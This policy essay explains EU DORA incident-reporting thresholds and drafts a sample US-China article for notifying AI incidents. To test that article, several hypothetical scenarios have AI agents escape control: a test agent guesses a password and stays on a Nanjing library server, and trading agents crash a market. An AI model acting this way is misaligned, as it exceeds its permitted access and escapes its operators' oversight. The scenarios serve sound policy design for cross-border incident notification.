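DORA, the EU law on computer failures in finance, uses a fixed set of questions, most of which have numerical answers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the test for a "major" incident, which a firm must report to its regulator. The incident must affect a critical service and, in most cases, meet at least two of six thresholds.

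| Criterion | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10 per cent of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30 per cent of the financial counterparts involved; more than 10 per cent of average daily transactions; or any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
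| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for a system that supports a critical function |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data | An effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

The one exception is that a successful, malicious and unauthorised intrusion that may lead to data losses needs no second threshold. The Commission reasons that an intrusion can have serious consequences even if nobody yet knows its effects. This exception is close to the intrusion rule, but the word "malicious" could make it hard to apply to AI. A bank that found an escaped test agent in its systems would have to decide whether an intrusion that nobody intended was malicious. If it decided not, it would have to count thresholds as for any other incident.

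Firms must combine incidents with the same apparent root cause if they happen at least twice within six months and together meet the test. Firms check for such groups every month, although the smallest firms are exempt. The rule covers only incidents within one firm, so if a faulty AI model caused one small failure at each of 50 banks, no bank would have a recurring incident to report. A government could spot the pattern only if it collected reports of minor incidents too.

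The Commission based the thresholds partly on existing guidelines for payment incidents, so drafting them took less extra work than the length of the table suggests.

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first results in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) Firms reported 3,383 major incidents that occurred in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, which implies the law covered about 19,000 firms. The count leaves out about 15 per cent of the incidents that firms had notified, because their final reports had not arrived by the February 2026 cutoff.

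Many of these major incidents were small. Almost 60 per cent affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and firms reported no costs or costs below €1,000 in about half. The authorities suggest this is because firms detected and contained the problems quickly, while banks argue that the thresholds are too low. Both explanations fit the figures, which include only incidents that crossed the thresholds.

The figures also don't show how many incidents firms should have reported but did not. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, said it had found no such case and had imposed no sanctions for late or missing reports, though its inspections were continuing, according to Paperjam's *The CSSF has received 326 reports of cyber incidents*. A regulator can examine a bank's records, but Washington and Beijing cannot examine each other's, so even perfect compliance in Luxembourg would be little evidence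 that rival states would comply.

### Where numbers still left room for judgement

Numerical thresholds help only if officials can find the numbers before the deadline. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send a second report with more details within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the second. *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), by AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, says that firms often cannot calculate the cost of an incident in real time. The supervisors' data give this some support, since the cost field was blank in about 15 per cent of reports, and some firms entered dates where the form asked how much money they had recovered.

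AFME's members would benefit from reporting less, but several of its other complaints are specific enough to be useful. It says a large bank often needs more than 24 hours to deal with even a minor problem. International banks easily meet the geographical threshold because their branches share systems, so AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) proposes raising it from two countries to three. AFME's earlier paper also wanted to abolish the rule on recurring incidents. A label such as "change management" can group failures that have little in common, such as a faulty control and an employee's mistake. Gomez and colleagues' procedure for AI at least separates technical, capability and contextual causes.

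The definition of an incident needs interpretation as well. In the European Banking Authority's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident*, Germany's financial regulator asks whether an attack on a bank's customers in their private lives compromises the security of the bank's own systems. The Authority is one of the three supervisors, which also found that one firm had applied the criteria differently for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector. Some national regulators applied a standard to reports that a rule had produced when, according to AFME, they decided for themselves that a reported incident was immaterial and did not pass it on.

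Banks also have to screen every incident to find out whether it is major, which takes staff in several offices and reporting teams on duty around the clock, as AFME points out. The supervisors' average of 0.18 reports per firm leaves this out. (AFME quotes the average as monthly, although it covers the whole year.)

DORA uses the fourth design for threats that have not yet become incidents, since firms may report significant ones but do not have to. AFME wants to keep these reports voluntary because advanced AI could reveal hundreds or thousands of threats, and compulsory reports might overwhelm regulators. The supervisors' report does not include the number of voluntary notices, so it is hard to tell how much firms share when they have a choice.

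### Thresholds for what a model can do

Negotiators could also set a threshold for the AI system itself, before any incident. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that Chinese regulators require developers of the most capable models to set such thresholds. Each developer would announce in advance how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities, which results would require a response, and what precautions it would then take. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The proposal covers precautions by developers, but governments could also agree to notify each other when a model reaches one of these thresholds.

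China has a possible model. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. This is a standard, because someone has to decide how far the barriers have fallen. It becomes more like a rule once the developer names a test and a score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by calling for at least one risk tier that no current model has reached, so developers must describe a danger they have not yet seen.

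A capability trigger has one advantage: the developer plans the test, much as a military plans a missile launch, so officials can prepare a notice when no crisis is under way. But a rival cannot see a test score the way it can see a launch, and a government has a reason to keep the score secret, because reporting it would reveal that one of its companies has a model unusually good at attacking computers. The notice could also concern a model that never escapes, or the wrong model if a weaker one escapes.

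The thresholds are more useful for deciding how quickly developers must report incidents to their own government. The EU code already varies its deadlines by type of harm, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A government could also vary them by the model's capability, for example by giving developers 24 hours to report an intrusion by a model above a yellow line and a week for a weaker model. Officials would still hear about both, but would have fewer urgent cases at once.

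### A sample article for the US-China channel

The following illustrative article combines a list with a general clause. It borrows its deadlines from DORA.

> 1. Each Party shall notify the other when it learns that (a) an AI system under its jurisdiction has gained access to a computer in the other's territory without the operator's permission, or (b) someone has copied the weights of a model named in the Annex without the developer's permission.
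>
> 2. Each Party shall also notify the other of any other incident involving an AI system under its jurisdiction if the effects have reached, or are likely to reach, the other's territory, and the other could mistake the incident for a deliberate act or could limit the harm by acting. A Party shall not withhold a notice because paragraph 1 does not list the event.
>
> 3. The first notice is due within four hours of a decision that paragraph 1 or 2 applies, and no later than 24 hours after the Party learns of the incident. Further details are due 72 hours after the first notice. If the incident may affect a system that commands nuclear forces, the first notice is due immediately.
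>
> 4. A Party may report later incidents with the same cause in monthly updates, unless the other Party could mistake them for a deliberate act or could limit the harm by acting sooner.
>
> 5. A Party that finds that neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 2 ever applied shall withdraw its notice and give its reasons. A notice is not an admission of fault.
>
> 6. Each Party shall require companies under its jurisdiction to report to it, within 24 hours of discovery, any incident that paragraph 1 or 2 may cover.

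Paragraph 2 does not use the word "serious". Its first question is about spread across a border, which was easier to judge than seriousness in Edelstein's study of outbreaks. There is no comparable evidence on how easy the question about mistaken intent is to judge.

The first example is a recurring type of event. At ten o'clock on a Monday morning, an American developer discovers that one of its test agents guessed a password and spent the weekend on a university library's server in Nanjing. The developer has until ten on Tuesday to tell the US government. If it takes the full 24 hours, the US government has until ten on Wednesday to tell the Chinese government, or less time if the duty desk reaches a decision early. A junior official can handle the case by checking whether the agent gained access and whether it had permission. If the same fault lets agents into four more libraries that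 month, those intrusions can be reported in an update.

Chinese engineers could compare the notice with the library's records, which should show when the agent entered and which files it opened. They could not check whether the developer made its discovery on Monday or whether anyone had sent the agent on purpose.

An unlisted event is harder. Suppose an American investment firm's AI agents, trading through valid accounts in Hong Kong, misread a news report and sell shares until the market falls 9 per cent in 20 minutes. The agents had permission to trade and nobody copied a model, so paragraph 1 does not apply. The firm must still tell Washington, because paragraph 6 extends to anything that paragraph 2 *may* cover. A senior official then must decide whether Beijing could mistake the crash for an economic attack. In a tense week it probably could, so a notice is due within four hours of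 that decision. The notice would come too late to stop the crash, but it might still prevent retaliation.

Beijing could obtain the exchange's order records and trace the accounts, but only the firm's own records would show whether software chose the trades or a person ordered them. If Washington said nothing, it could not use the list as an excuse. But it could still claim that no reasonable person would have mistaken the crash for an attack, and Beijing would find that hard to disprove.

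In the third case, China warns the United States, and the warning turns out to be a false alarm. A Chinese developer tells Beijing that its agent appears to have entered a hospital's network in Ohio. Beijing cannot find out within 24 hours whether the agent had permission, so it sends the notice, and the hospital disconnects its appointment system for an afternoon. Two days later, the developer learns that the hospital had hired a security firm to test its defences and had agreed to the firm's use of the agent.

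Beijing then withdraws the notice and names the security firm. DORA has a similar procedure, reproduced by Glama, for firms that find an incident they reported as major never met the criteria. Washington can confirm the explanation by telephoning the hospital. If Beijing's only explanation were that the agent had never left the developer's laboratory, Washington would have more trouble confirming it, because a government could give the same explanation to hide a real intrusion. American investigators would then want to examine the hospital's access records before closing the case.
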